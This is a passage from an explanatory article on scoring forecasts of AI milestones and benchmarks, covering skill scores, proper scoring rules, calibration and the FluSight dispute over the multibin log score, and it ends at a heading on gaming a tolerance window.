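For Finley, E is about 2,655.6. He could have got at most 147.4 more forecasts right than expected by chance, and he got 52.4 more right, so his score is 0.355. (Stephenson's table has 0.365, but his formula also gives 0.355.) According to Murphy, the mathematician M. H. Doolittle had already derived the same score in 1888. Doolittle claimed no scientific value for it. He thought Finley's real mistake was to average over two very different kinds of forecast, and that correcting the average for chance only made its worthlessness "less apparent".

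The table gives the formulas with the values for both sets of forecasts.

| Measure | Formula | Milestone Set | Finley |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportion correct | (a + d)/n | 0.80 | 0.966 |
| Hit rate | a/(a + c) | 0.60 | 0.549 |
| False alarm ratio | b/(a + b) | 0.40 | 0.720 |
| False alarm rate | b/(b + d) | 0.13 | 0.026 |
| Frequency bias | (a + b)/(a + c) | 1.00 | 1.96 |
| Critical success index | a/(a + b + c) | 0.43 | 0.228 |
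| Peirce score | a/(a + c) − b/(b + d) | 0.47 | 0.523 |
| Heidke score | (a + d − E)/(n − E) | 0.47 | 0.355 |

Finley has a much higher proportion correct than the forecaster of the Milestone Set, but a lower Heidke score. A forecaster who said "yes" to ten of the 40 milestone questions at random would get 25 right on average. The actual forecaster got 32 right, which is 7 of the 15 possible additional correct answers, for a Heidke score of 0.47. Someone who always says "no" gets zero on both the Heidke and the Peirce scores.

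The two scores are equal for the Milestone Set because the forecaster said "yes" exactly as often as milestones arrived. They differ for Finley, who forecast tornadoes more often than they occurred. When events are rare, false alarms barely affect the Peirce score, because the false alarm rate divides them by the large number of non-events. If Finley had raised 144 false alarms instead of 72, his false alarm ratio would have risen from 72% to 84%, but his Peirce score would have fallen only from 0.523 to 0.497. The online CAWCR guide therefore suggests that the Peirce score may be more useful for frequent events. For a set like the Milestone Set, where a quarter of the events occurred, either score is reasonable.

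A verifier should print the formula next to any score, because the names aren't standardized. Stephenson uses "Gilbert skill score" for Gilbert's ratio without a correction for chance, while the NOAA Space Weather Prediction Center's *Forecast Verification Glossary* uses almost the same name for the corrected version. The Peirce score is also called the "true skill statistic" and the "Hanssen–Kuipers discriminant".

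### Raising the hit rate by saying "yes"

A forecaster can raise their hit rate just by saying "yes" more often. Suppose the forecaster of the Milestone Set tosses a coin for each of the 30 "no" forecasts and changes it to "yes" on heads. On average, this turns two of the four misses into hits and adds 13 false alarms.

| Rule | Hits | False alarms | Hit rate | False alarm ratio | Frequency bias | Proportion correct | Peirce score |
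|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original forecasts | 6 | 4 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.0 | 0.80 | 0.47 |
| Half of the "no" forecasts changed at random | 8 | 17 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 2.5 | 0.53 | 0.23 |
| Always "yes" | 10 | 30 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 4.0 | 0.25 | 0.00 |

A claim that a forecaster "predicted 80% of the milestones" fits the middle row, where half of the "no" answers had become coin tosses. Conversely, a forecaster can game the false alarm ratio by saying "yes" only once, to a near-certainty. This will probably produce no false alarms, but the hit rate will be just 10%.

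CAWCR therefore recommends reporting the hit rate together with the false alarm ratio. The base rate should be reported too, because random "yes" forecasts have an expected false alarm ratio of one minus the base rate. In the Milestone Set that would be 75%, so a ratio of 40% is better than random guessing. If 60% of the milestones had arrived, a ratio of 40% would be no better than guessing. The best practice is to publish all four counts so that readers can calculate any of these measures.

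Forecasting "yes" more often can add hits without adding false alarms. With a threshold of 50%, the four yes-or-no calls in Forecast A give two hits and one miss. With a threshold of 30%, the 35% forecast for a score of 60 also becomes a "yes", which gives three hits and no false alarms, because the extra "yes" follows the forecaster's own ranking rather than a coin flip. But a verifier who picks 30% after seeing the outcome is choosing the rule to fit the result. The four calls also aren't independent, since a score can't pass 60 without passing 40.

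Even a complete table can mislead if it mixes questions with very different base rates. Suppose a set contains 20 questions about benchmark records, of which 18 settle "yes", and 20 about dangerous capabilities, of which two do. A forecaster who says "yes" to every benchmark question and "no" to every other question gets 18 hits, two false alarms, two misses and 18 correct negatives. The pooled Peirce and Heidke scores are both 0.80. Within each group, though, both scores are zero because the forecaster gave the same answer every time. Hamill and Juras (2006) examined how several standard weather scores, including Gilbert's score corrected for chance, can misestimate skill when base rates vary. Telling the groups apart takes some knowledge, but readers who already know that benchmark records are usually broken learn nothing from this forecaster. Separate tables for each type of question avoid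 the problem if each type has enough questions.

### Three or more bins

With more than two bins, the table has a row for each forecast bin and a column for each outcome. In the following invented example, a forecaster predicts whether the year-end score on each of 50 benchmarks will be below, near or above its past trend.

| | Outcome below | Outcome near | Outcome above | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
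| Forecast "below" | 12 | 2 | 1 | 15 |
| Forecast "near" | 7 | 16 | 2 | 25 |
| Forecast "above" | 1 | 2 | 7 | 10 |
| Total | 20 | 20 | 10 | 50 |

The 35 correct forecasts lie on the diagonal, so the proportion correct is 70%. The hit rate is 60% for "below", 80% for "near" and 70% for "above". The forecaster said "near" the trend 25 times and "below" it 15 times, but 20 outcomes fell in each of those two bins. This suggests that the forecaster chose the middle bin when unsure.

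The Heidke score works as before, but the verifier has to decide how often each bin would come up by chance. Environment Canada, which uses such tables for seasonal forecasts of below-normal, near-normal and above-normal conditions, calculates the score in two ways. The first method assumes fixed frequencies of 40%, 20% and 40%. Random forecasting in the example would then be expected to give 0.4 × 15 + 0.2 × 25 + 0.4 × 10 = 15 correct forecasts, and the score is (35 − 15)/(50 − 15), or 0.57. The second method uses the observed frequencies, which here are 40%, 40% and 20%, so the expected number rises to 18 and the score falls to 0.53.

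The gap comes mostly from the "near" forecasts. With the fixed frequencies, the forecaster gets credit for recognising that near-trend outcomes would be common that year. With the observed frequencies, the random forecasts used for comparison already reflect this. Murphy argues that using observed frequencies underestimates skill for this reason, a point he credits to H. H. Clayton in 1889. However, fixed frequencies need a source, and AI benchmarks have no equivalent of a long climate record. Other reference forecasts are possible, and the forecasting software described in the Developmental Testbed Center's *Binary Categorical Skill Scores* lets users set the comparison themselves.

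The Heidke score also weights all errors equally. When the outcome is "above", a forecast of "below" lowers the score no more than a forecast of "near". Environment Canada therefore reports errors of two categories separately. In the example, two of the 25 forecasts of "below" or "above" (8%) were wrong by two categories.

In 1992, Gandin and Murphy proposed building the size of the error into the score. *Equitability revisited* (Hogan, Ferro and colleagues, 2010) restates their two requirements for calling a score equitable. All random forecasters, including those who always give the same answer, must have the same expected score, usually zero. The score must also be a weighted sum of the entries in the table. According to Stephenson, the Peirce score is the only one that meets both requirements for yes-or-no forecasts.

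Gilbert's chance-corrected score isn't equitable, although many meteorologists call it the "equitable threat score". If only one of two events occurs and a forecaster assigns a single "yes" at random, the score is 1 half of the time and −1/3 the other half, so it averages 1/3 when it should average zero. The Peirce score would be 1 or −1, which averages to zero.

With three bins, the requirements leave some freedom. If an error costs the same in both directions, there are six weights to choose. Three conditions make each constant forecast score zero, and one makes a perfect forecast score 1, so two weights remain free. Joseph Gerrity found a convenient way to fix them, also in 1992. For each edge between two bins, the verifier divides the share of outcomes above the edge by the share below it. In the example this gives 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 for the lower edge and 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 for the upper one.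 Each combination of forecast and outcome then gets points for every edge:

- the ratio itself, if the forecast and the outcome both lie below the edge;
- one divided by the ratio, if both lie above it;
- minus 1, if the edge lies between them.

The weight is the average over all edges. A correct "above" gets (1/1.5 + 1/0.25)/2, or 2.33.

| | Outcome below | Outcome near | Outcome above |
|---|---|---|---|
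| Forecast "below" | 0.88 | −0.38 | −1.00 |
| Forecast "near" | −0.38 | 0.46 | −0.17 |
| Forecast "above" | −1.00 | −0.17 | 2.33 |

A correct forecast of "above", the rarest bin, earns 2.33 points, about five times as much as a correct "near", and an error of two bins loses more points than an error of one. Multiplying each weight by its count and dividing the sum by 50 gives a Gerrity score of 0.56. Someone who always said "above" would score zero, because the points earned on the fifth of questions where that was correct would cancel the losses on the rest.

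The Gerrity score can also be calculated more simply. CAWCR notes that any table with K bins can be split into K − 1 yes-or-no tables, for example by asking whether the outcome fell in a given bin or higher. The Gerrity score is the average of their Peirce scores. For "near or above", the hit rate is 27/30 and the false alarm rate is 8/20, which gives a Peirce score of 0.50. For "above", the rates are 7/10 and 3/40, which gives 0.625. The separate scores are also worth reporting because they show that this forecaster was better at spotting results above the trend than at telling "below" from "near".

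The weights for rare bins make the Gerrity score unstable in small sets. If only two of the 50 outcomes had been "above" and the rest had split evenly, a correct "above" would carry a weight of 12.5. Forecasting "near" instead of "above" for one of those two outcomes would then lower the score by 0.25. The US National Weather Service had this problem when it calculated the weights from the sample a user selected. According to slides by Kluepfel, it added a correction to reduce the instability and considered going back to long-run climate frequencies. *A New Equitable Score Suitable for Verifying Precipitation in NWP* takes its weights from the local climate, and claims that its score is less sensitive to sampling for forecasts that are already skilful.

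The Gerrity score also needs bins with a natural order, such as ranges of benchmark scores, risk levels or arrival years. The Heidke score works even for unordered categories, such as the possible answers to "which company will hold the record?", because it depends only on whether the forecaster named the right category.

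## Scoring the probabilities in all the bins

A verifier has to score the probabilities themselves to give a 99% forecast more credit than a 51% one. The simplest way is to award forecasters the probability they put on the bin that came up, which would earn Forecast A 0.25 points. Bröcker and Smith (2006), in *Scoring Probabilistic Forecasts*, call this the naive linear score and warn against it because it rewards exaggeration. If A's forecaster believes the stated probabilities, they can expect to earn an average of 0.05² + 0.20² + 0.40² + 0.25² + 0.10² = 0.275 points by reporting them, but 0.40 by claiming to be 100% sure of bin 3.

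### Proper scores

A score is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probabilities they believe, judged by those probabilities. It is strictly proper if every other report has a worse expected score.

The best-known example is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. For a yes-or-no question it is (p − d)², where p is the stated probability and d is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose a forecaster believes the probability is q but reports p. With probability q the event happens and the score is (1 − p)², and otherwise the score is p². The expected score is therefore

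q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q − 2pq + p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The forecaster can't change q(1 − q), and (p − q)² is zero only when p equals q. An honest report therefore has a better expected score than any other.

Forecast A gives a 35% probability to a score of 60 or more. If the forecaster believes that figure, reporting 35% gives an expected Brier score of 0.2275, compared with 0.25 for reporting 50% and 0.35 for reporting 0%. If the verifier used the absolute error instead of its square, honestly reporting 35% would give an expected error of 0.455 and reporting 0% only 0.35, so the forecaster would do better by reporting no risk.

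Bröcker and Smith point out that an improper score can, on average, rate some other forecast above the distribution from which the outcomes were drawn. Using a proper score therefore matters even when nobody is trying to game it, as in a comparison of two computer models.

### Three scores for Forecast A

For more than two bins, the Brier score is the sum of squared errors over all of them:

Brier score = Σ (pₖ − dₖ)²

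Here pₖ is the probability of bin k, and dₖ is 1 for the bin containing the outcome and 0 for the rest. The outcome of Forecast A fell in bin 4, so its score is 0.05² + 0.20² + 0.40² + (0.25 − 1)² + 0.10² = 0.775. The best possible score is 0 and the worst is 2. On a yes-or-no question, this formula counts the same error once for each of the two bins, so it gives double the score of the yes-or-no version. Both versions are in use, so a published "Brier score of 0.3" is hard to interpret unless the verifier says which version they used.

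The logarithmic score, or log score, uses only the probability of the bin that came up:

Log score = ln p(outcome)

For Forecast A, the score is ln 0.25 = −1.386. Scores closer to zero are better. Many meteorologists reverse the sign, use logarithms to base 2 and call the result "ignorance", which is 2 bits for Forecast A. If two forecasters' scores differ by one bit, one gave the outcome twice the probability that the other did. I. J. Good introduced the score in 1952 and suggested that the UK Met Office's funding should vary with it.

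The ranked probability score takes account of the order of the bins. Edward Epstein introduced it in 1969 in a short journal note, and it became a major tool of forecast evaluation, according to *Scoring Systems for Probabilistic Forecasts of Ranked Categories based on the RPS* (2014). Its formula resembles Brier's but uses running totals:

Ranked probability score = Σ (Pₖ − Dₖ)²

Pₖ is the total probability of bins 1 to k, and Dₖ is 1 if the outcome fell in any of those bins and 0 otherwise.

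| Bins up to | Forecast A, running total | Outcome, running total | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.0025 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.0625 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0 | 0.4225 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 1 | 0.0100 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 1 | 0 |
| Sum | | | 0.4975 |

The first four rows are the yes-or-no Brier scores for reaching 20, 40, 60 and 80. Most of the total comes from the edge at 60, which the forecaster gave only a 35% chance of reaching. Some verifiers divide the sum by the number of inner edges, which gives 0.124 here.

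All three scores are strictly proper. The proof above carries over to the Brier score, with Σ (pₖ − qₖ)² in place of (p − q)². The ranked probability score is a sum of proper scores, so an honest forecaster does best on every term. For the log score, Bröcker and Smith derive strict propriety from the Kullback–Leibler inequality, a standard result in information theory.

Forecast B, also invented, uses the same bins but swaps the probabilities of bins 1 and 3, giving 0.40, 0.20, 0.05, 0.25 and 0.10. The outcome is again bin 4. The last column shows how a forecast of 20% in every bin would score.

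| Score | Forecast A | Forecast B | Equal probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier (lower is better) | 0.775 | 0.775 | 0.800 |
| Log (higher is better) | −1.386 | −1.386 | −1.609 |
| Ranked probability (lower is better) | 0.4975 | 0.9525 | 0.600 |

B does as well as A and slightly better than equal probabilities on the first two scores. It does much worse than both on the third, because its largest probability was three bins away from the outcome.

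### Should distance count?

Statisticians have disagreed since at least the 1970s about whether a score should depend on how far the forecast probabilities were from the outcome. Boero, Smith and Wallis (2011), in *Scoring rules and survey density forecasts*, argue that most people would consider a forecast better if its largest probability was next to the outcome rather than far from it, and that the Brier score doesn't reflect this difference. Jose, Nau and Winkler (2009), in *Sensitivity to distance and baseline distributions in forecast evaluation*, object that the usual scores ignore the order of the outcomes. They construct families of strictly proper scores that are sensitive to distance, so a verifier can take distance into account without giving forecasters a reason to misreport their probabilities.

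The opposing view is that a score should depend only on the probability given to the outcome that occurred. Such scores are called local, and with three or more bins the log score is the only proper one, apart from changes of scale. *Some Comparisons among Quadratic, Spherical, and Logarithmic Scoring Rules* (Bickel, 2007) gives a reason to want a local score. When someone is unsure which of two forecasters to trust, Bayes' rule implies that each outcome should multiply the odds between them by the ratio of the probabilities they gave it. Only the log score is consistent with this rule. Forecasts A and B both gave bin 4 a probability of 25%, so that outcome is no evidence for either forecaster over the other.

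Scores that aren't local can also produce rankings that look unfair. Suppose a third forecaster put 70% on bin 3 and 30% on bin 4. This forecaster gave the outcome more probability than A did, but has a worse Brier score (0.98 against 0.775) because the rest of the probability was all in one wrong bin. Bickel notes that students would probably object to being graded like this.

Du's *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2020) makes a similar criticism of distance-sensitive scores. Its example involves continuous forecasts with two peaks, but the problem also arises with bins. Suppose one forecaster thinks the year-end score depends on whether a new model comes out in time, and puts 50% on bin 2, 50% on bin 4 and nothing on bin 3. Another puts 60% on bin 1 and 40% on bin 3. If the outcome is bin 3, the first forecaster gets the better ranked probability score, 0.50 against 0.72, despite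 having ruled that bin out. The ranking isn't absurd, because the first forecaster was never more than one bin off, but anyone who had relied on bin 3 being impossible would disagree with it.

Wheatcroft (2019), in *Evaluating probabilistic forecasts of football matches*, argues that examples like these can't settle the dispute, because a single outcome doesn't show which forecast was better. He asks which score most reliably identifies the better forecaster over many matches. He converted bookmakers' odds on 39,343 matches into probabilities of a home win, a draw and an away win. In his simulations, one forecaster knew the true probabilities and a rival used those of a similar match. When their forecasts differed only slightly, the log score identified the better forecaster most often, followed by the Brier score and then the ranked probability score. When the forecasts differed more, the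 log score still tended to do best, but the other two were about equal.

This is good evidence against the ranked probability score for football, but it's weaker for AI milestones. With only three outcomes in football, the distance between them matters little, and no forecaster of AI progress knows the true probabilities. Wheatcroft leaves the comparison of two imperfect forecasters to future work. Proper scores can disagree about which of the two is better, however much data there is. Du compares two forecasters of a quantity with a bell-shaped distribution, one whose forecasts are too wide by some factor and one whose forecasts are too narrow by the same factor. On average, the forecaster who is too wide gets the better log score, and the one who is too narrow gets the better continuous ranked probability score, a version of Epstein's score for forecasts without bins. A verifier who is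 mainly worried about overconfidence therefore has a reason to use the log score.

Boero and colleagues tested the scores on real binned forecasts from the Bank of England's survey of outside economists. The economists put probabilities on ranges of UK inflation two years ahead, with four bins at first and six later. Over 36 quarterly surveys from 1998 to 2006, the survey average did better than the Bank's own Monetary Policy Committee on all three scores, although none of the differences was statistically significant.

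The choice of score mattered more for individuals. Among 16 regular respondents, the rankings by Brier score and by ranked probability score had a correlation of 0.76. One respondent often put all the probability on two bins. Four of this person's forecasts missed completely and had Brier scores between 1.50 and 1.58, even though inflation landed much further from the favoured bins in some quarters than in others. The ranked probability score separated these forecasts clearly, and Boero and colleagues recommend it for surveys of this kind.

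Scores tend to disagree less as the number of questions grows. Bickel examined five years of exams at Stanford in which 1,030 students gave probabilities for four possible answers to each question. On single questions, the correlation between rankings by the log score and by the quadratic score, which is equivalent to Brier's, was as low as 0.906. Over whole exams of 15 questions, it was 0.991. In an older experiment, 72 participants forecast stock prices in five bins, and the correlation was only 0.864 even after averaging over ten sessions.

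The practical recommendations are easier to reconcile than the arguments. Du recommends that verifiers always include the log score, while Murphy suggested in 1970 that they at least report the ranked probability score alongside the Brier score when outcomes are ordered. For benchmark scores and arrival years, reporting both the log score and the ranked probability score satisfies both recommendations and takes almost no extra work.

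Neither score suits someone who cares about a single threshold. Wheatcroft advises a gambler with a yes-or-no bet to evaluate the yes-or-no forecasts separately. Likewise, the company that needs security measures at a score of 60 should evaluate only the forecasts for that edge. A and B both gave it 35%, so they were equally good for this company. If a missed milestone would harm the company more than a false alarm, it needs an asymmetric score, because the Brier score weights the two errors equally.

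### Zero probabilities

If the outcome falls in a bin to which the forecaster gave zero probability, the log score is minus infinity, and no number of good forecasts can make up for it. In the Bank of England survey, this happened in 12 forecasts by four of the 16 regular respondents, so Boero and colleagues stopped using the log score for individuals.

The severe score is defensible because the forecaster had called the outcome impossible, but many forecasters round their answers. In nine of those 12 forecasts, every probability was a multiple of 10%, so a zero could have meant anything up to about 5%. Some platforms prevent zeros. Metaculus, for example, doesn't accept probabilities below 0.1%. Elsewhere, a verifier can replace zeros with a small minimum probability, but the minimum chosen can change which forecaster scores best.

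Suppose one forecaster put 50% on the right bin in nine questions and 0% in the tenth, while another put 30% on the right bin every time. The second forecaster's average log score is −1.20. If the 0% is raised to a minimum of 1%, the first forecaster averages −1.08 and wins, but with a minimum of 0.1%, the first averages −1.31 and loses. Boero and colleagues reject such replacements for this reason. A verifier who still wants to use the log score has to fix the minimum before the outcomes are known, and it's worth checking whether a different one would change the ranking. The verifier also has to lower the probabilities in the other bins to keep the total at 100%. Otherwise the forecaster is scored on probabilities that add up to more than 100%, and the score is no longer proper.

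The Brier and ranked probability scores stay finite even when a forecast gave zero probability to what happened. However, they barely distinguish between very small probabilities. If a yes-or-no event happens, a forecast of 1% has a Brier score of 0.980 and a forecast of 0.01% has a score of 0.9998, although the second probability is a hundred times smaller. For rare but dangerous milestones, that hundredfold difference may matter a lot.

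### Bin widths and forecasts with different bins

All three scores depend on where the bin edges are. The table shows Forecast A with some of its bins merged and the same outcome.

| Bins | Brier | Log | Ranked probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original five | 0.775 | −1.386 | 0.4975 |
| Bins 3 and 4 merged | 0.175 | −0.431 | 0.075 |
| Bins 1 and 2 merged | 0.795 | −1.386 | 0.495 |

Merging the modal bin with the bin containing the outcome makes the forecast look excellent, although the forecaster's opinion hasn't changed. Coarser bins can never worsen the log score or the ranked probability score, but they can improve or worsen the Brier score. When Boero and colleagues recalculated their scores with four bins throughout, every respondent's score improved, as expected. Scores from a five-bin question and a ten-bin question are therefore not comparable.

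Bins of unequal width are also a problem for the ranked probability score, because it weights every edge equally. Good Judgment Open's question on Humanity's Last Exam has edges at 50, 55, 65 and 75. Probability placed one bin away from the correct one receives the same penalty whether that bin is five points wide or ten.

When two forecasters answered the same question with different bins, the safest method is to merge bins until both forecasts have the same edges. This needs no assumptions, but it discards detail, and it fails if the forecasts share few edges. The alternative is to turn each forecast into a continuous curve, for example by spreading each bin's probability evenly over its range, and to calculate the continuous ranked probability score. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) gives the formula:

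CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx

F(x) is the forecast probability of a value up to x, y is the outcome, and 1{y ≤ x} is 1 if the outcome is at or below x and 0 otherwise. scoringrules' *The theory of proper scoring rules* explains that this is the yes-or-no Brier score added up over every possible threshold, so the number and width of the bins no longer affect the score directly. If the outcome is 62.7, Forecast A scores 6.9 and Forecast B scores 16.0. The score is in benchmark points and equals the absolute error when the forecast is a single number, so Forecast A did as well as a single-number forecast that missed by about seven points.

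The continuous ranked probability score depends on the scale, as Du warns. Suppose one forecaster predicts a time horizon of exactly 4 hours, another predicts exactly 40, and METR then measures 16. In hours, the errors are 12 and 24, so the first forecaster scores better. But time horizons have tended to grow by doubling, and in doublings the errors are 2 and 1.3, so the second scores better. Changing the scale doesn't affect the difference between two forecasters' log scores, but a verifier using the continuous score has to choose hours or doublings beforehand. In a binned question, the verifier makes the same choice when deciding whether to put the bin edges at 5, 10 and 15 hours or at 4, 8 and 16.

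### Calibration and Murphy's split

The verifier groups the forecasts by stated probability and checks how often the event happened in each group. This shows what a forecaster did well or badly, which an average score doesn't. Suppose the "yes" and "no" forecasts in the Milestone Set used three stated probabilities.

| Stated probability | Questions | Milestones that arrived | Observed frequency |
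|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20 | 1 | 5% |
| 30% | 10 | 3 | 30% |
| 70% | 10 | 6 | 60% |

A reliability diagram plots the observed frequency against the stated probability. A well-calibrated forecaster's points lie close to the diagonal. Here the middle point is on the diagonal and the other two are below it, so the forecaster's probabilities were slightly too high. The evidence for this is weak, because both points would have been exactly on the diagonal if one more milestone had been reached in each of those two groups.

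The average yes-or-no Brier score for these forecasts is 0.14. In 1973, Murphy showed how to split such a score into three parts, building on a two-part version by Frederick Sanders:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

- Reliability = (1/N) Σ nⱼ(pⱼ − oⱼ)²
- Resolution = (1/N) Σ nⱼ(oⱼ − o)²
- Uncertainty = o(1 − o)

N is the number of questions, nⱼ is the number in group j, pⱼ is the group's stated probability, oⱼ is its observed frequency, and o is the base rate in the whole set.

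Reliability measures how far the stated probabilities were from the observed frequencies, so despite its name, lower is better. Resolution measures how much the groups' observed frequencies differ from the base rate, so higher is better. The WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group describes resolution as the ability to sort events into groups that turn out differently. Uncertainty depends only on the outcomes.

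For the Milestone Set, reliability is (20 × 0.05² + 10 × 0² + 10 × 0.10²)/40, or about 0.004. Resolution is (20 × 0.20² + 10 × 0.05² + 10 × 0.35²)/40, or about 0.051. With a base rate of 25%, uncertainty is 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875.

The next table adds two more invented forecasters for the same 40 questions. One gives every milestone the base rate of 25%. The other, who appeared in the first section, gives 40% to every milestone that arrives and 10% to every one that doesn't.

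| Forecaster | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milestone Set | 0.004 | 0.051 | 0.1875 | 0.140 |
| Always 25% | 0 | 0 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| 40% or 10% | 0.0975 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 | 0.0975 |

The forecaster who always says 25% is perfectly calibrated, because a quarter of the milestones were reached. But nobody can use these forecasts to decide which milestones to prepare for, and they have the worst Brier score of the three. The forecaster with the worst calibration has the best score, because the outcomes in the two groups were completely different. Good calibration is therefore weak evidence of skill unless the resolution is reported too.

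The split is exact only if all forecasts in a group have the same probability. Grouping a 62% forecast with a 68% forecast makes it approximate. When there are many small groups, chance differences between them make both reliability and resolution look larger than they are.

Forecasts with many bins are even harder to group. Boero and colleagues note that six bins and probabilities in steps of 10% allow 3,003 possible forecasts, and most of the forecasts in their survey were effectively unique. A verifier can avoid this problem by choosing one threshold and reducing every forecast to the probability that the outcome is above it, as Galbraith and van Norden did in 2008 with the Bank of England's forecasts. For benchmark forecasts, this could mean a separate reliability diagram for each important bin edge.

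The uncertainty term also explains why Brier scores from different sets of questions aren't comparable. If half the milestones arrive, someone who always states the base rate scores 0.25. If a tenth arrive, the same strategy scores 0.09. A forecaster with a score of 0.12 would do well on the first set but worse than the base rate on the second. Verifiers therefore usually convert Brier scores into skill scores.

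The same problem arises within one survey when people skip questions. One respondent to the Bank of England survey had the best ranked probability score, but had missed the last two surveys, when inflation was unusually high and most forecasters did badly. Boero and colleagues adjusted for this by separating the part of each score that depends only on the outcomes and replacing it with its value for all 36 surveys. That respondent fell from first to fourth, and another rose from sixth to first. Boero and colleagues found no pattern in who skipped which survey, and treated the gaps as random. That assumption would be much harder to defend on a public forecasting platform, where people choose their own questions.

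## Giving credit for near misses and stated ranges

Forecast A's modal bin was 40 to 60 and the outcome fell in the next bin up, which many readers would call nearly right. A verifier can count such near misses as right by setting a tolerance window. The forecaster may also have stated an interval, such as "80% likely to be between 25 and 80", which needs a different test because the forecaster chose it, not the verifier.

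### Tolerance windows

The simplest test counts the forecasts whose modal bin was at most one bin from the outcome. The earlier invented table has 50 forecasts of whether a benchmark score would fall below, near or above its trend. The modal bin was correct in 35 of them and off by one in 13, so 96% were within one bin. The other two were off by two bins.

Someone who always answered "near" would have scored 100%, compared with the 96% achieved, because the middle of three bins is never more than one bin from the outcome. With five bins and evenly spread outcomes, someone who always named bin 3 would be within one bin 60% of the time. The share of forecasts within a tolerance therefore means little unless the verifier also reports the best constant answer's score.

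A tolerance can also be a distance from the forecast's median on the benchmark's scale. Linear interpolation puts the median of Forecast A at 52.5. If the outcome is 62.7, the error is 10.2 points, so the forecast fails with a tolerance of ten points and passes with eleven. Corrections to the outcome can matter as much as the choice of tolerance. When Epoch AI revised the OSWorld result, the median forecast's error doubled to 12.6 points, which would have changed a pass to a fail with a ten-point tolerance.

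Both tests reduce the forecast to one bin or one number. A third option is to add up the probability that the forecaster put inside the window. Forecast A has 0.75 within one bin of the outcome and Forecast B only 0.40, a difference that does not show up in their Brier and log scores. The organisers of the US influenza forecasting competitions used the logarithm of this sum as a score for several years.

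### The FluSight dispute

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) has run these competitions, known as FluSight, since the 2013/14 season. Each week, teams gave probabilities for the week the flu season would start, the timing and height of its peak, and the percentage of doctor visits for influenza-like illness one to four weeks ahead. According to *Applying infectious disease forecasting to public health*, the CDC adopted the log score in 2014/15 and modified it before the next season.

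The modified version is the multibin log score:

Multibin log score = ln(p₍y−d₎ + … + p₍y₎ + … + p₍y+d₎)

Here y is the bin containing the outcome and d is the number of neighbouring bins that count on each side. CDC's *Forecast Evaluation* gives an example with d = 1. A forecast puts 20% on the flu season starting in week 44, 30% on week 45 and 10% on week 46. If the season starts in week 45, the score is ln 0.6, or −0.51, whereas the ordinary log score would be ln 0.3, or −1.20. In later seasons the CDC allowed one week either side for timing and 0.5 percentage points either side for illness levels. The illness bins were 0.1 points wide, so five bins counted on each side.

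Giving credit for near misses was sensible because a forecast that is wrong by a tenth of a percentage point is just as useful to a health official as one that is exactly right. The CDC also revises its illness figures as more reports come in, and a score with a tolerance changes less when a revision moves the outcome by a bin or two.

The multibin log score isn't proper. *An extended note on the multibin logarithmic score used in the FluSight competitions* (Bracher, 2021) expands on a 2019 letter that made this objection. The multibin score equals a constant plus the ordinary log score of a blurred forecast, in which each bin's probability is averaged with its neighbours'. Because the ordinary log score is proper, forecasters do best when the blurred version matches their beliefs, so they have to submit a forecast that is sharper than their beliefs.

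In Bracher's simplest example, a forecaster thinks the flu season is equally likely to peak in week 3, 4 or 5. Reporting this honestly gives an expected score of −0.270. Claiming to be certain of week 4 gives a perfect score of 0 in all three cases, since weeks 3 and 5 are within the tolerance. In another example, the forecaster gives week 4 a probability of one third and weeks 2, 3, 5 and 6 one sixth each. The report with the highest expected score puts 50% each on weeks 3 and 5 and nothing on week 4, even though the forecaster considers week 4 most likely. Its expected score is −0.462, compared with −0.637 for an honest report.

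Bracher then applied the method to real forecasts that a successful team at Los Alamos National Laboratory had submitted for the whole United States in 2016/17. He adjusted each forecast using only its own probabilities, not the outcome. The average score improved for all seven quantities. For illness levels one week ahead, it rose from −0.30 to −0.19, equivalent to raising the typical probability inside the window from 74% to 83%. The other gains were smaller, such as from −0.62 to −0.59 for the height of the peak. The adjusted forecasts of illness levels were rows of spikes with gaps between them, and Bracher thought they were unlikely to help health experts.

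He strongly doubted that any team had cheated on purpose. But forecasters often tune their models on past seasons to get the best score, which could produce the same distortion without anyone noticing.

Reich and other forecasters published a reply about which scores are useful in public health, emphasizing interpretability. *Accuracy of real-time multi-model ensemble forecasts for seasonal influenza in the U.S.* (Reich, McGowan and colleagues, 2019) shows the appeal of giving credit for near misses. It converts the average log score of a combination of 21 models back into a probability, which was 0.337 for the severe 2017/18 season. An official can read this as an average probability of about 34% on values that the CDC considered accurate. With bins a tenth of a point wide, the probability of the exact bin would be much smaller and would make even a good forecast look poor.

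Reich and colleagues accepted that the multibin score could encourage teams to alter their forecasts, but said the teams in their network had not done so. Most of the 21 models had been tuned to the ordinary log score. However, the weights used to combine them had been tuned to the multibin score, and Bracher worried that such tuning could distort forecasts unintentionally. The distortion was probably limited, because weights can only mix existing forecasts and can't add spikes wherever the score would reward them.

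The probability inside a window is easy to interpret, which is a good reason to publish it but not to rank forecasters by it. Bracher suggested evaluating forecasts with a proper score and adding more readable measures as a supplement. Some proper scores already give credit for near misses. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, compared the average scores of 26 FluSight models and found that the continuous ranked probability score agreed remarkably well with the multibin score. A verifier can therefore give much the same credit for near misses without giving forecasters an incentive to misreport.

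According to *Fast and accurate influenza forecasting in the United States with Inferno*, the CDC returned to counting only the correct bin in the 2019/20 competition. *Accurate influenza forecasts using type-specific incidence data for small geographic units* attributes the change to Bracher's letter and the reply. The CDC kept a floor of −10 on the log score for forecasts that gave the outcome little or no probability. A floor also makes the log score improper, but this hardly matters in practice because a forecaster gains by rounding a bin down to zero only if they think it less than about 0.01% likely.

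### Gaming a one-bin window with Forecast A

The incentive is just as strong with five bins. Suppose the forecaster believes the probabilities in Forecast A and the verifier uses the multibin score with one bin on each side.

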